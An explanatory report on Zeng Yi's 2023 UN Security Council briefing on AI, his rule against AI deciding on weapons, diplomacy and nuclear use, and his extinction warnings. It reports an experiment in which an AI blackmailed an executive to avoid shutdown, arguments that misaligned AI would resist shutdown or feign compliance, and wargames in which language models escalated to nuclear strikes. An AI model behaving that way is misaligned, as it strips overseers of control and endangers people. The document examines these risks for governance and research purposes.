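# Zeng Yi's July 2023 briefing to the UN Security Council on the risks of AI

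## What was the meeting of 18 July 2023, and who was Zeng Yi?

On 18 July 2023, the United Nations Security Council held its first formal meeting on artificial intelligence. Three people briefed its members: António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General; Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic; and Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Zeng told the Council that AI should not make life-and-death decisions for people, that it carries a risk of human extinction, and that the Council should consider forming a working group on AI. UN documents call him Yi Zeng, with his given name first. He is not the machine-learning researcher of the same name who works in the United States.

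### The Council, the briefing and Britain's reasons

The Security Council has 15 members and primary responsibility for international peace and security. Under Chapter V of the United Nations Charter, all UN member states agree to carry out its decisions. According to the United Nations' *Peace and Security*, the Council can impose sanctions or even authorise the use of force. A substantive decision needs nine votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it. Procedural decisions also need nine votes but cannot be vetoed.

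Article 29 of the Charter lets the Council create whatever subsidiary bodies it thinks it needs, so it could lawfully have set up the working group Zeng proposed. The article appears under the heading "Procedure", which suggests, but does not prove, that nine votes would have been enough.

The Council uses none of these powers in a briefing. The UN Security Council's *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2024), which updates the working methods in force in 2023, describes a briefing as a meeting where invited speakers inform the members, who may then make statements. The Council passes resolutions and presidential statements in a separate format called an "adoption". It invites outside speakers under rule 39 of its rules of procedure, and they have no vote. According to the official record, the UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023), the meeting opened at 10.05 a.m., the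 three briefers spoke, the 15 members made their statements, and the meeting closed at 12.15 p.m. Nobody had tabled a text, and the Council made no decisions.

Zeng briefed the Council by video, not in person. *Exec tells first UN council meeting that big tech can't be trusted* (Lederer, 2023), the Associated Press report of the day, describes both his speech and Clark's as video briefings. A caption in UN Photo's *Security Council Meets on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) also places him "on screens", but this is weak evidence by itself because a screen can also show a speaker who is sitting in the chamber.

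Britain was able to call the meeting because it held the Council's presidency, which rotates monthly, for July, and it had its own work on AI to promote. The meeting was part of a wider British campaign, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a preview by Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council. The government had published a white paper on AI regulation in March, and on 7 June Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had announced that Britain would host the first major summit on AI safety that autumn. James Cleverly, the foreign secretary, chaired the Council meeting and mentioned the summit in his statement.

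Council members had already discussed subjects related to AI in 2021, when they held meetings on cybersecurity and on technology in peacekeeping. In May of that year, China, Kenya and Mexico also organised a meeting on emerging technologies under the Arria formula, which is informal and produces no official decision. Security Council Report expected members to disagree about whether the Council was the right place to discuss AI.

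Britain set out topics for the meeting in a concept note, which its ambassador, Woodward, circulated with her *Letter dated 14 July 2023 from the Permanent Representative* (2023). The note gives about equal space to AI's uses and dangers. The uses include early warning of conflicts, real-time monitoring of ceasefires, more accurate mine clearance, and forecasts of where people will flee. The dangers include cyberattacks, deepfakes aimed at peacekeepers, and help with designing weapons of mass destruction. One sentence mentions experts' warnings that more general AI, "as yet undeveloped", might endanger humanity, so Zeng was addressing a theme that Britain had already raised.

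The note ends with three questions for members:

- How can they promote safe and responsible AI while seizing its opportunities for sustainable development?
- How can AI improve the UN's own tools for peace and security, and what safeguards would its effects on peace operations require?
- How can the Council better monitor and prevent the risk that AI makes conflicts worse?

Britain suggested modest steps, such as taking account of AI in the Council's existing mandates and resolutions, and did not ask for a new body. Zeng's proposed working group can be read as an answer to the third question, and it went further than Britain had asked.

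### Zeng Yi in July 2023

Zeng was a scientist who worked on both AI systems and the rules for them. He directed the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance at the Academy's Institute of Automation. Lederer reports that he also headed the Academy's Brain-inspired Cognitive Intelligence Lab and co-directed a China-UK research centre on AI ethics.

In 2019 he led the drafting of the Beijing AI Principles, a set of ethical standards for AI research and use, which the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence released on 25 May. Xinhua's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019) lists the other bodies behind them: Peking University, Tsinghua University, two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and an industry league that included Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent. The principles thus had the support of most of China's AI establishment.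 One clause of the *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* (2019) encourages continuous research on the potential risks of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. Zeng raised the same subject at the UN four years later.

He had also worked inside the UN system. UNIDIR's *Yi Zeng*, a biography on the site of the UN's disarmament research institute, lists him as a member of the expert group on AI ethics at UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture. The group's 24 members drafted what became UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI, which all 193 member states adopted, though it does not bind them. In a November 2020 talk, *Building Ethical AI for the Human-AI Symbiotic Society*, Zeng (2020) presented visions of AI centred on human beings alongside others centred on ecology and the cosmos.

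In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Zeng signed it, as recorded in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that works on the dangers of advanced AI. His centre, the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, also surveyed Chinese opinion on the letter. Its *Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"* (2023) uses anonymous online answers from 566 people across the country, collected by 4 April, within two weeks of the letter's publication. About 92 per cent already knew of "giant AI models", so the group was informed and probably not typical.

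In May, Zeng signed a second text, the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Chinese technology news site TechNode counted more than 370 signatories, of whom three were Chinese experts: Zeng and two researchers from Tsinghua University. When Zeng warned the Council about extinction in July, he was therefore repeating a position he had already signed.

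### "My personal view"

Zeng began by offering the Council his "personal view" of AI as a force for good. Formally, he spoke only for himself, and nothing he said committed the Chinese government. Britain had put him on the list of speakers, and the president invited him as an individual. China had its own seat, and its ambassador, Zhang Jun, thanked both outside briefers and then stated China's policy.

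The phrase cannot establish whether he was independent of Beijing. The Chinese Academy of Sciences is a state institution. UNIDIR also lists him as a board member of China's national governance committee for next-generation AI, without saying when he joined. The *Global Times*, which printed the briefing the next day, belongs to the Communist Party's *People's Daily*. Zeng ended on "a shared future for all", which is similar to Zhang's "a community of a shared future for humankind", a standard formula of Chinese diplomacy. Both men wanted the UN at the centre of AI governance.

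But the two speeches differed. Zhang accused certain developed countries of seeking technological hegemony and obstructing others' progress, a complaint Zeng did not make. Zeng talked about extinction and superintelligence, words Zhang did not use. The most likely explanation is that Zeng held his own views on long-term risk, which he had made public years earlier, and that Chinese officials and editors found them tolerable. Neither the disclaimer nor the overlap between the speeches shows whether anyone in government saw Zeng's speech beforehand.

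### Clark's briefing

Clark spoke just before Zeng and argued mainly that governments "cannot leave the development of artificial intelligence solely to private-sector actors", because only private firms had the computers, data and capital to build the most powerful systems. He saw misuse and unpredictability as the two sources of danger in the systems themselves. An AI system that helps people understand biology may also help them make biological weapons. Clark also said that developers do not understand how their systems work, and compared them to people who build engines without knowing the science of combustion. Once a system is in use, people find new purposes for it, and faults may emerge that nobody saw during development.

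Clark then asked the members to picture AI as a workforce that firms can trade at the speed of a computer, and that gets cheaper as its skills improve. He argued that whoever sells this labour gains political influence, and only a handful of firms were then selling it. He proposed testing as the remedy. There were no standards or even best practices for checking advanced systems for discrimination, misuse or safety, so governments knew less than the companies they were supposed to regulate. In *AI Safety and Corporate Power*, where he posted his remarks, Clark (2023) explained that he saw safety and the concentration of power as linked. He thought that a world that solved safety but neglected the concentration of power might become so unstable that solving safety would matter little.

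Clark had an interest as a founder of one of the firms in question. Lederer reported the sceptics' worry that regulation would favour rich early movers, since smaller rivals could not afford to comply. Clark himself had warned of a version of this danger, regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control its own regulators. He argued that governments with good tests of their own would be harder to capture. That is plausible, but it depends on who designs the tests, and he did not say who should.

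Zeng's briefing hardly touches any of this. He did not mention companies or tests, and spoke instead to states about their weapons, diplomats and nuclear arsenals. Clark said nothing about nuclear weapons or extinction. He was concerned that people do not understand AI systems, a problem that measurement might reduce. Zeng's objection was that the systems themselves understand nothing, including people, and no test result would make such a system fit to take a decision on a person's behalf. Clark also told the Council that any failed approach to regulation would start with "grand policy ideas" that lacked good measurement behind them. He spoke before Zeng and was not referring to him, but a UN framework for AI with no method of evaluation is fairly open to that criticism.

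### Two texts of one speech

There are two versions of Zeng's briefing, one in the UN Security Council's meeting record and one that he published on 19 July. The published text appeared in the *Global Times* and on the website of his centre, the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, as *AI for the good of international peace and security*.

Both cover the same points in the same order. Zeng says that researchers have neglected the use of AI for biodiversity, climate action and peace, and he describes a system his team built to find common features among World Heritage Sites. He argues that current AI has no real understanding, so people must not let it make decisions about life, diplomacy or weapons. He warns of extinction in both the near and the long term. He then proposes a working group, demands that humans keep the final say over nuclear weapons, and calls for the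 UN to lead on a global framework.

The wording of the published text and the meeting record differs throughout, usually without consequence, but the passage on diplomacy is an exception. In the published text, Zeng says only that automated negotiation "could be catastrophic for mankind" and gives no reason. In the meeting record, he explains that AI might "exploit and amplify human limitations and weaknesses such as deception and distrust". The UN's press release from that day, *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence*, shows that he said something similar aloud. It reports his warning that AI "may use and extend human limitations and weaknesses" in such talks. He seems to have added the reason when he spoke, or dropped it before publication.

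The evidence on extinction is more mixed. The published text refers to AI "replacing and causing the extinction of humankind", but "replacing" is absent from the meeting record. The press release again matches the record on the main claim, that both near-term and long-term AI carry a risk of extinction. But it also quotes Zeng as saying that people have no protection against "AI's utilization of human weakness", which is nearly the wording of the published text. The record has the more polished "possibility that AI can exploit human weaknesses". Likewise, his demand for "sufficient" human control of weapons became "adequate" in the record. UN editors evidently tidied his English, so the record is reliable for what he argued and a little less so for his exact phrasing.

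The opening also differs. The text published in the *Global Times* begins with the benefits of AI for sustainable development, and the disclaimer about a "personal view" appears only in the meeting record.

Quotations from the briefing below come from the meeting record, which is the official text and contains the fuller argument on diplomacy. This report notes where the published text differs in substance.

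## Which decisions did Zeng say AI must not make, and why?

Zeng's rule was that AI may help people decide but must never decide in their place. He applied it to weapons, to negotiations between states and to nuclear war, and he based it on a claim about what AI systems are. In the UN Security Council's meeting record the argument takes up only a few sentences. It runs roughly like this:

1. Current AI systems, including generative ones such as chatbots, process information but have no real understanding.
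2. Something with no real understanding is not truly intelligent, and people cannot trust it as a responsible agent.
3. Only a responsible agent should make decisions on people's behalf.
4. So people may use AI to assist them but should never let it replace their own decision-making.

Zeng's argument depends on the assumption that only a responsible agent should decide, though he never says so outright. A lack of understanding isn't enough to rule out letting a machine decide, since a thermostat understands nothing and people let it decide when to turn on the heating. He seems to have in mind decisions that require someone who understands what is at stake and can answer for the result.

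Two of Zeng's statements are also slightly at odds. He says that people cannot trust AI as a responsible agent "to help humans make decisions", but a little later he says that they should use it "to assist us". The statements are consistent if AI helps only as a tool. For example, an analyst might use it to search satellite images, but should not follow its advice on the assumption that it is better than their own judgment. Zeng does not explain how to tell when AI is replacing people rather than assisting them.

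### War and weapons

Lethal autonomous weapon systems can select and attack people without a human deciding on each attack. Zeng conceded that the world had no broad consensus on them, but he thought it clear that AI should not directly make life-and-death decisions for humans. He did not mention a treaty or a deadline. Guterres had gone further a few minutes earlier, announcing that his next policy brief would call on states to finish negotiating a legally binding ban by 2026. The ban would cover lethal autonomous weapons that work without human control or oversight and that cannot be used in compliance with international humanitarian law.

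Zeng's demand was broader in another respect, because he wanted human control of every AI-enabled weapon system, including those that do not choose their own targets. He wanted this control to be "adequate, effective and responsible". His only example was that operators must not suffer cognitive overload, which happens when a system gives people more information or requests than they have time to weigh. If a system proposes a new target every thirty seconds and an officer has to approve each one, a human formally makes every decision, but after an hour the officer is probably approving targets because the machine has seemed right so far. If overload is a failure of control, then human control requires an operator who has enough time and information to refuse a target. Zeng did not say how much time operators need or who would check that they have it.

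Zeng also wanted to prevent the spread of AI weapons because people were very likely to abuse the technology, a reason that would hold even if AI understood everything. But software is hard to contain. Guterres had just told the Council that AI tools, unlike nuclear material or chemical and biological agents, can move around the world and leave very little trace. Zeng proposed no way to inspect AI comparable to counting centrifuges or weighing uranium.

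### Diplomats, chatbots and the uses he favoured

Zeng also opposed automating diplomacy, especially negotiations between countries, because AI might exploit human weaknesses such as distrust. This concern is in tension with his main argument, because an AI that understood people better would also be better at exploiting their weaknesses, which could make it a more dangerous negotiator.

Zeng objected to chatbots that write "I think" and "I suggest" when there is no "I" in the model. He called this strange, misleading and even irresponsible, although the version published by the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance has "very funny" in place of "strange". The complaint follows from his argument, because users who mistake a chatbot's output for somebody's considered opinion will give it the trust that he reserves for responsible agents. This is the easiest of his rules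 to carry out, since developers can change how their systems talk. But it might not achieve much, because a chatbot that writes "the best option is" instead of "I think the best option is" sounds, if anything, more authoritative.

Zeng also recommended that governments use AI to detect disinformation and misunderstandings between countries, and to defend networks instead of attacking them. He offered his team's system for comparing World Heritage Sites as an example of AI that connects cultures. He thought military AI and AI for peace were closely related but differed in important ways.

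That distinction is hard to draw in the technology itself because it depends on the user's purpose. A program that finds flaws in a network so that the owner can repair them can also find them for an intruder. And if, as Zeng says, AI understands nothing, it would probably struggle to spot a misunderstanding between two governments.

### The nuclear decision

Zeng said that humans should always "maintain and be responsible for" the final decision on nuclear use. He said this near the end of the briefing, after recalling a boy who had asked him whether an AI-assisted nuclear bomb could save people from an asteroid by blowing it up or pushing it off course. Zeng thought the idea scientifically doubtful and very risky, but he preferred it to using AI to help people attack one another with nuclear weapons, because it would at least solve a problem for humankind. He also repeated that a nuclear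 war cannot be won and must never be fought, a sentence the leaders of the five permanent members had jointly endorsed in January 2022.

Few people in the chamber would have disagreed. Guterres had asked that morning for agreement never to withdraw human control of nuclear weapons. Britain, France and the United States had made a similar commitment in 2022, but China and Russia had not.

Zeng's rule covers the "final" decision, but software could detect a launch, estimate the damage and rank the possible responses before a president makes that decision. The rule would allow this unless his demand for effective control, which he made about weapons in general, applies to the software's advice as well as the president's order.

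### Does the rule depend on AI's lack of understanding?

Zeng did not define "real understanding". He may have meant the ability to grasp a subject well enough to reason about new cases. The view that AI lacks this ability was common in 2023 but is very hard to maintain now. "A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT", which Anthropic published in October 2026, refutes a central hypothesis of computer science. 3-SAT is the problem of whether some choice of true and false values can satisfy a long list of short logical conditions, and the hypothesis was that solving it takes time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. An internal version of Anthropic's model Claude found the core of the algorithm with no human input, which suggests that it does more than "seem intelligent", at least in mathematics.

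He may instead have meant that AI does not understand what death is to a being that can die, which no proof could demonstrate. He hinted at this when he said that AI would not know what we mean by "humans, death and life". On this reading, a theorem about 3-SAT is irrelevant, but another argument is needed. Zeng did not explain why lacking this understanding would make a system's decisions worse if it could predict accurately who would die and rank the outcomes as a thoughtful person would.

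Mathematics also suits AI better than war does, because a computer can check a proof line by line, while nobody can check a decision to attack until it has had its effects. Even brilliant mathematics by an AI is therefore poor evidence that it would judge well in a crisis, and someone could reject Zeng's premise entirely and still not want to give AI control of any weapons.

Accountability can justify the rule. An officer who orders an unlawful strike can face a court, a minister can lose office, and both know this beforehand. Nobody can hold an AI system to account in this way, however capable it is. Zeng leaned towards this view when he asked humans to be "responsible for" the nuclear decision as well as to make it.

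Commanders can fairly be blamed only for what they could roughly foresee and could have stopped. As long as autonomous weapons are unpredictable, accountability therefore requires control. It would not be enough for a commander to accept liability for everything a weapon does, because the commander would then answer for deaths that nobody had decided on and that the commander could not have foreseen or stopped. If the weapons became predictable, and also better than soldiers at telling civilians from fighters, following the rule would lead to more deaths, and its defenders would have to argue that it was still justified. The case for the rule is much easier to make for nuclear weapons, because the decision to use them is very rare and nobody can undo it.

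### Language models in simulated crises

Whether AI is predictable enough is partly an empirical question. Researchers have studied it by having language models play or advise states in invented crises. An early experiment, six months after the briefing, was *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024). It simulated eight fictional nations, all run by the same model, over 14 turns. Each turn, the model picked from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in three starting situations and ran each combination ten times. They scored every action for severity, from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear strike.

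All five models escalated at the start, even when the scenario contained no initial conflict. In that neutral scenario, GPT-3.5 changed most, with its average escalation score rising from about 10 to 26. Nuclear strikes made up about 7 per cent of the actions of GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without safety training, which once justified an attack with "We have it! Let's use it." The figure was roughly 0.2 per cent for GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat, while GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never launched a nuclear strike in any scenario.

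Rivera and colleagues called the work a proof of concept. The world was heavily simplified, several nations had conflicting goals from the start, and results of this kind depend on how researchers word the prompts. The models are also long obsolete, and the experiment is mostly of historical interest.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used stronger models and a richer game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led two rival nuclear powers, modelled loosely on the Cold War superpowers, in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The options ranged from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war.

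In 95 per cent of the games at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, and 76 per cent escalated to threats of strategic nuclear attack. Full strategic nuclear war occurred only three times. No model chose any of the eight options that conceded something to the opponent. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one, so a government that had tested it only without a deadline would have thought it quite restrained.

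These numbers are much weaker evidence than they appear. The rules gave territory to whichever side escalated more, so escalating helped a model win. Payne told the models that one of the leaders was unpredictable and tolerant of risk. Two of the three strategic nuclear wars happened because the game imitated accidents by sometimes replacing a chosen action with a more severe one. No humans played the same game for comparison, and 21 games are too few for firm statistics.

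A much larger test had less alarming results. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues wrote 151 scenarios and put them to eight models as multiple-choice questions, with real countries as the decision-makers. They asked every question five times and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, every model recommended nuclear use in under 2 per cent of its answers. Nuclear threats were more common, at 8 to 22 per cent depending on the model.

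Both studies tested GPT-5.2. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 64 per cent of Payne's games but almost never recommended nuclear use in Jensen and colleagues' questionnaire. The two figures are not directly comparable, because a game has many turns and a questionnaire has only one. Still, the gap suggests that much of the behaviour comes from the situation people put the model in, including what they reward.

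The models' inconsistency should worry a government more. All five answers to the same escalation question agreed only 43 per cent of the time, and for 24 per cent of the questions a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The researchers had no human answers for comparison, and human experts also disagree with one another, but a government would not keep an adviser who changed position on nuclear threats when asked the same question again.

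*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* cites a finding that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes an experiment on this effect that uses a board game in which only one side has nuclear weapons. Launching them is always the winning move, so a launch may only show that the model followed the logic of the game. Several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch, but all nine played when the same choice was a move in the game, so a refusal to discuss nuclear strikes is a weak safeguard.

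The experiments give Zeng some support on diplomacy. In Payne's games, Claude's announcements matched its actions 84 per cent of the time when the stakes were low. At middling levels of escalation, it went further than it had announced in 70 per cent of cases. A negotiator that gains trust and then abuses it could plausibly behave this way, although the game allowed and rewarded bluffing. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) reports a simulated dispute between allies over Greenland, using newer models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. All eight models escalated more when the instructions primed them for coercion, which is close to what Zeng feared, since a distrustful government would get a more distrustful negotiator. Framing the dispute in terms of norms strongly reduced escalation, so a government that wanted restraint could probably get more of it.

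In the experiments, the models' recommendations varied with deadlines, wording and chance. That is a reason to keep people in charge whether or not the models understand anything, which the experiments don't establish. The experiments also expose a gap in Zeng's distinction between AI that assists people and AI that replaces them. Rivera and colleagues warned that people who rely on an AI adviser may carry out its proposals with minimal thought, which leaves the adviser effectively in charge. An overloaded weapon operator may likewise approve a system's proposals with little thought.

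### What states have agreed since

States have gone furthest on nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use them. Each government reported this in its own account of the meeting, without a joint statement, but China still accepted what Zeng had asked for sixteen months earlier. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said something similar. Nobody can verify these political promises, and they concern the decision itself, so software may still shape the advice behind it.

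The UN General Assembly, where all member states have a vote, has also passed non-binding resolutions on the subject. In December 2024 it passed its first resolution on AI in the military domain, with only Russia and North Korea voting against. A year later more than 100 states voted for a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command and control, which passed although the United States and Russia voted against it. The American vote suggests that a government can promise human control and still not want the Assembly to define what that involves.

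Autonomous weapons have proved harder to regulate. The Assembly's disarmament committee approved the first resolution on them on 1 November 2023, less than four months after the briefing. There is no sign that Zeng had anything to do with it. The resolution followed nearly a decade of effort towards a treaty, according to the Ploughshares Monitor's *A first-ever resolution on autonomous weapons* (2023). On 2 December 2024 the Assembly called for informal consultations in New York in 2025, according to Klare's *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions* (2024).

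The main talks took place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where a group of government experts finished three years of work on 5 September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) describes the group's final report as significantly watered down, but reports that a record number of states supported negotiating binding rules.

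On 21 November 2026, governments agreed to begin drafting rules, according to The Science Diplomat's "U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty" (November 2026). The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules. The Associated Press report *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (Arab News, 2026) instead describes a softened deal to extend discussions for two more years. Both accounts are fair, because the governments left the main question open. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) explains that countries have two years to suggest regulations, which could be legally binding or optional. Guterres had wanted a finished ban by the end of 2026, but states will now have at best a draft in 2028.

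## Why did Zeng warn of human extinction, and what did he mean by living with AI?

Zeng gave the Council two reasons to fear extinction. In the near term, AI might exploit human weaknesses, and people had found no way to protect themselves. In the long term, nobody had given superintelligence a practical reason to protect humankind, and finding one might take decades. Because the first argument concerns AI that understands nothing and the second concerns AI that outdoes people at everything, someone can reject one and accept the other. The two are easy to confuse. Glenn (2023), in *UN Security Council meeting on Artificial Intelligence on July 18, 2023*, reports that Zeng asked for near-term and long-term strategies against extinction "from superintelligence", which leaves out the near-term argument.

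### From exploited weakness to extinction

Zeng makes the near-term argument in a single sentence of the UN Security Council's meeting record, adding only that such an AI would not know what life and death are. His starting point is reasonable, since a slot machine exploits human weakness very well without understanding what money is.

But swindlers and propagandists have exploited human weakness for thousands of years without wiping out humanity. Zeng needed to explain why AI would be so much worse, and he didn't. His passage on diplomacy suggests one way it could be: AI increases distrust between two governments until they go to war, perhaps with nuclear weapons. He never makes that connection himself, and even a nuclear war might leave survivors. His argument, as given, supports a fear of catastrophe better than a fear of extinction.

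His later work fills a little of the gap. In *Rethinking the Redlines Against AI Existential Risks*, Zeng, Guan and colleagues divide an AI catastrophe into three stages: something triggers a failure, the failing system starts to harm people, and the harm grows until it threatens everyone. Each stage offers a chance to intervene, for example by blocking dangerous commands or slowing the spread of the damage. But they do not explain how manipulation by an AI would grow into something that kills everyone.

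Zeng came closest to an explanation in late April 2026, when he joined US senator Bernie Sanders's panel on AI risk at the Capitol by video from Beijing. According to the transcript in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*, he said that people lose control if they hand decisions to AI, or if they can no longer tell whether, when and how to step in. The MIT physicist Max Tegmark described an experiment in which an AI learned that a chief executive was about to shut it down, found evidence of an affair in the company's email, and threatened to tell the executive's wife. Zeng described this as AI "using human weaknesses to go against humans".

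It is a much better example than anything in the briefing. An AI that can manipulate whoever controls its off switch may keep running long enough to do greater damage, though that damage still needs explaining.

*Red teaming existential risk from AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that forecasts more than about five years ahead are almost useless for policy, and that any estimate should start from the base rate of human extinction, which is zero. The base rate is a weak objection because nobody could be around to record human extinction, so the rate would be zero however great the danger was. The point about policy is stronger. Zeng gave no probability, so the Council had no way to weigh extinction against the wars already on its agenda.

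### A superintelligence with no reason to protect people

The long-term argument assumes that someone will build a superintelligence, that it will act on reasons of its own, and that human survival will then depend on what it does. Even if all of this is true, a superintelligence could have no reason to protect people without having a reason to kill them. Pigeons do fine in cities, for example, even though most residents have no reason to protect them.

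On Sanders's panel, David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, supplied the missing step between indifference and extinction. People wipe out other species without hating them when they destroy habitat for some project, and Krueger thought a superintelligence would most likely do the same to people. A system with the wrong goal would also resist anyone who tried to switch it off, because it could not pursue that goal once off. Indifference is then enough to cause extinction if developers get the goal wrong and nobody can stop the system in time.

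Giving a superintelligence reasons would only work if it already cared about what those reasons appeal to. If Zeng meant incentives, people would have to offer it something it could not get more easily without them, and it is hard to think what that would be. He more likely meant moral motives. In China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), an interview from February, he hopes that superintelligence will develop empathy and altruism by itself, and warns that it could turn out "super-malevolent" instead. He expects the usual method of training a model to behave well, using people's feedback, to fail for superintelligence.

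Zeng's estimate that it may take decades to find a way to make superintelligence protect people has become more alarming since 2023. In the paper on redlines, Zeng and colleagues cite a 2021 survey in which the most common forecast for human-level AI was around 2050, which would leave time to look for a solution. Krueger told Sanders that superintelligence might take about five years and that twenty would be a surprise. If Zeng and Krueger are both right, superintelligence will arrive long before anyone finds one.

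### What other species have to do with it

Right after the long-term argument, Zeng told the Council that people may need to change how they treat one another, other species and the environment. He attributed this to "preliminary research" and did not explain how it related to superintelligence. His other work helps explain the remark. There he uses "symbiosis" to mean a lasting society in which humans, AI and other living things adapt to and benefit one another, though the word appears in neither text of the briefing.

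The research was probably the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *Principles on Symbiosis for Natural Life and Living AI* (2023), which Zeng and two colleagues had drafted six months earlier. They argue that if people cannot live in harmony with existing forms of life, new forms of life that match or exceed human intelligence will be less likely to live in harmony with people. Sanders read out a blunter version from one of Zeng's talks, in which Zeng said superintelligence "may see humans as humans see ants today" and asked why it should be kind to people if they are not kind to other life.

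The principles require superintelligence not to harm people or stand by while they come to harm. People must respect its privacy and not do to it what they would not want it to do to them. They must also not threaten the survival of advanced AI as a group for their own benefit, except in the face of an extreme existential risk. None of this applies to current AI, which the drafters class as lifeless, so Zeng can object to chatbots that write "I" and still propose rights for future AI.

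Zeng had held this outlook for years. His slides in 2020 included the phrase "AI for Optimizing Symbiosis". *Principles on Artificial Intelligence for Biodiversity Conservation* (2022), from the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, called for AI development to shift from a human-centred towards an ecology-centred approach.

A later, undated set of slides, Zeng's *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI*, has the heading "From Risk Prevention to Optimizing Symbiosis". The "from" and "to" are a bit misleading, because he wants both. In the paper on redlines, Zeng and colleagues explain that prevention starts from distrust of AI and symbiosis from trust, and they keep strict limits in case an AI's inner morality fails. AI must not:

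- evade human oversight;
- help anyone take action against whole populations without their consent;
- change the rules that run infrastructure and the environment without human authorisation;
- independently research technologies that do not benefit humanity.

### How "super co-alignment" is supposed to work

Alignment usually means making an AI's goals fit human ones. Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society*, argue that this cannot run in one direction only. People will be unable to judge a superintelligence well enough to correct it, and it would have no reason to keep conventional human values anyway. Their alternative has roughly five steps:

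1. While AI is still controllable, developers give it a basic self: a sense of its own body, a store of its own experience, and an awareness of its abilities and of how its actions affect others.
2. They add theory of mind, which is the ability to work out what others think and want, and emotional empathy, so that the AI comes to care about others' interests as its own.
3. Moral intuition grows out of this, followed by moral reasoning and finally by altruistic behaviour that nobody has to order.
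4. Meanwhile, automated tools check the AI's values from outside, locate and explain any mismatch with human values, and correct it. People keep the ultimate decision and set limits that the AI may not cross.
5. Once AI reaches or passes human level, people and AI revise their values together.

The checks are there because empathy alone does not make a system safe. A system with a good theory of mind can work out what people need, but it can also deceive them more skilfully, a risk acknowledged in the paper. The inner morality is there because outside checks may miss a system that only pretends to comply.

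The paper is a proposal and reports no experiment of its own. Zeng and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which agents with empathy and self-imagination put others first when interests conflicted. Zeng's slides list older work on the sense of self and on empathy, including a robot that recognises itself in a mirror, a robot model of pain, and a model that reproduces the rubber-hand illusion, in which people feel that a fake hand is their own. These are tests of components in simple systems, and they cannot show that the components would together produce morality in a superintelligence. The joint revision of values is untested and will remain so for now, because the paper limits it to AI at or above human level.

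Zeng and colleagues base their model of moral growth on mammals, whose care for their young gradually extended to mates, kin and larger groups. But evolution favoured that care because it helped offspring survive. An AI has no young, so developers would have to supply some other pressure that rewards real concern over a good imitation of it.

The plan is also unclear about who decides when people and AI disagree. People are supposed to have the final say, but the values are supposed to be joint, and the AI is supposed to rebuild its own safety boundaries by reasoning about them. If its reasoning is faulty, those boundaries will be faulty too. Giving the AI a self may add to the danger. Zeng and colleagues predict that superintelligence will demand a right to exist, and Tegmark told Sanders that a smart enough AI with any goal will already want to avoid being shut down early. Zeng and colleagues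 admit that there is "no guarantee" of harmony, and that failure on either side would mean failure overall.

### Would better human conduct make AI kinder?

Zeng answered Sanders by calling AI a "mirror". His institute had sorted the safety threats from AI into 94 classes and found a counterpart for each in human society. He concluded that AI learns its bad behaviour from human data, so if people become kinder, their data should eventually reflect that.

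That is plausible, but even if everyone reformed tomorrow, a superintelligence could still learn from centuries of records of war and slavery. The 94 matches are also weaker evidence than they look, because people have done nearly everything that one agent can do to another. Almost any threat would therefore have a human counterpart, whether or not AI had copied it. If Tegmark is right, an AI could resist shutdown simply because shutdown would interfere with its goal.

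The remark about ants relies on reciprocity instead, so it assumes that a superintelligence would already hold a moral view, namely that it is fair to treat people as they treat weaker creatures. Good conduct would make a difference only if a superintelligence had some moral sense but based its treatment of people on their example or their record. A superintelligence with a more generous morality might protect people however badly they had behaved, as adults protect badly behaved children, and one with no morality would not care how they had behaved.

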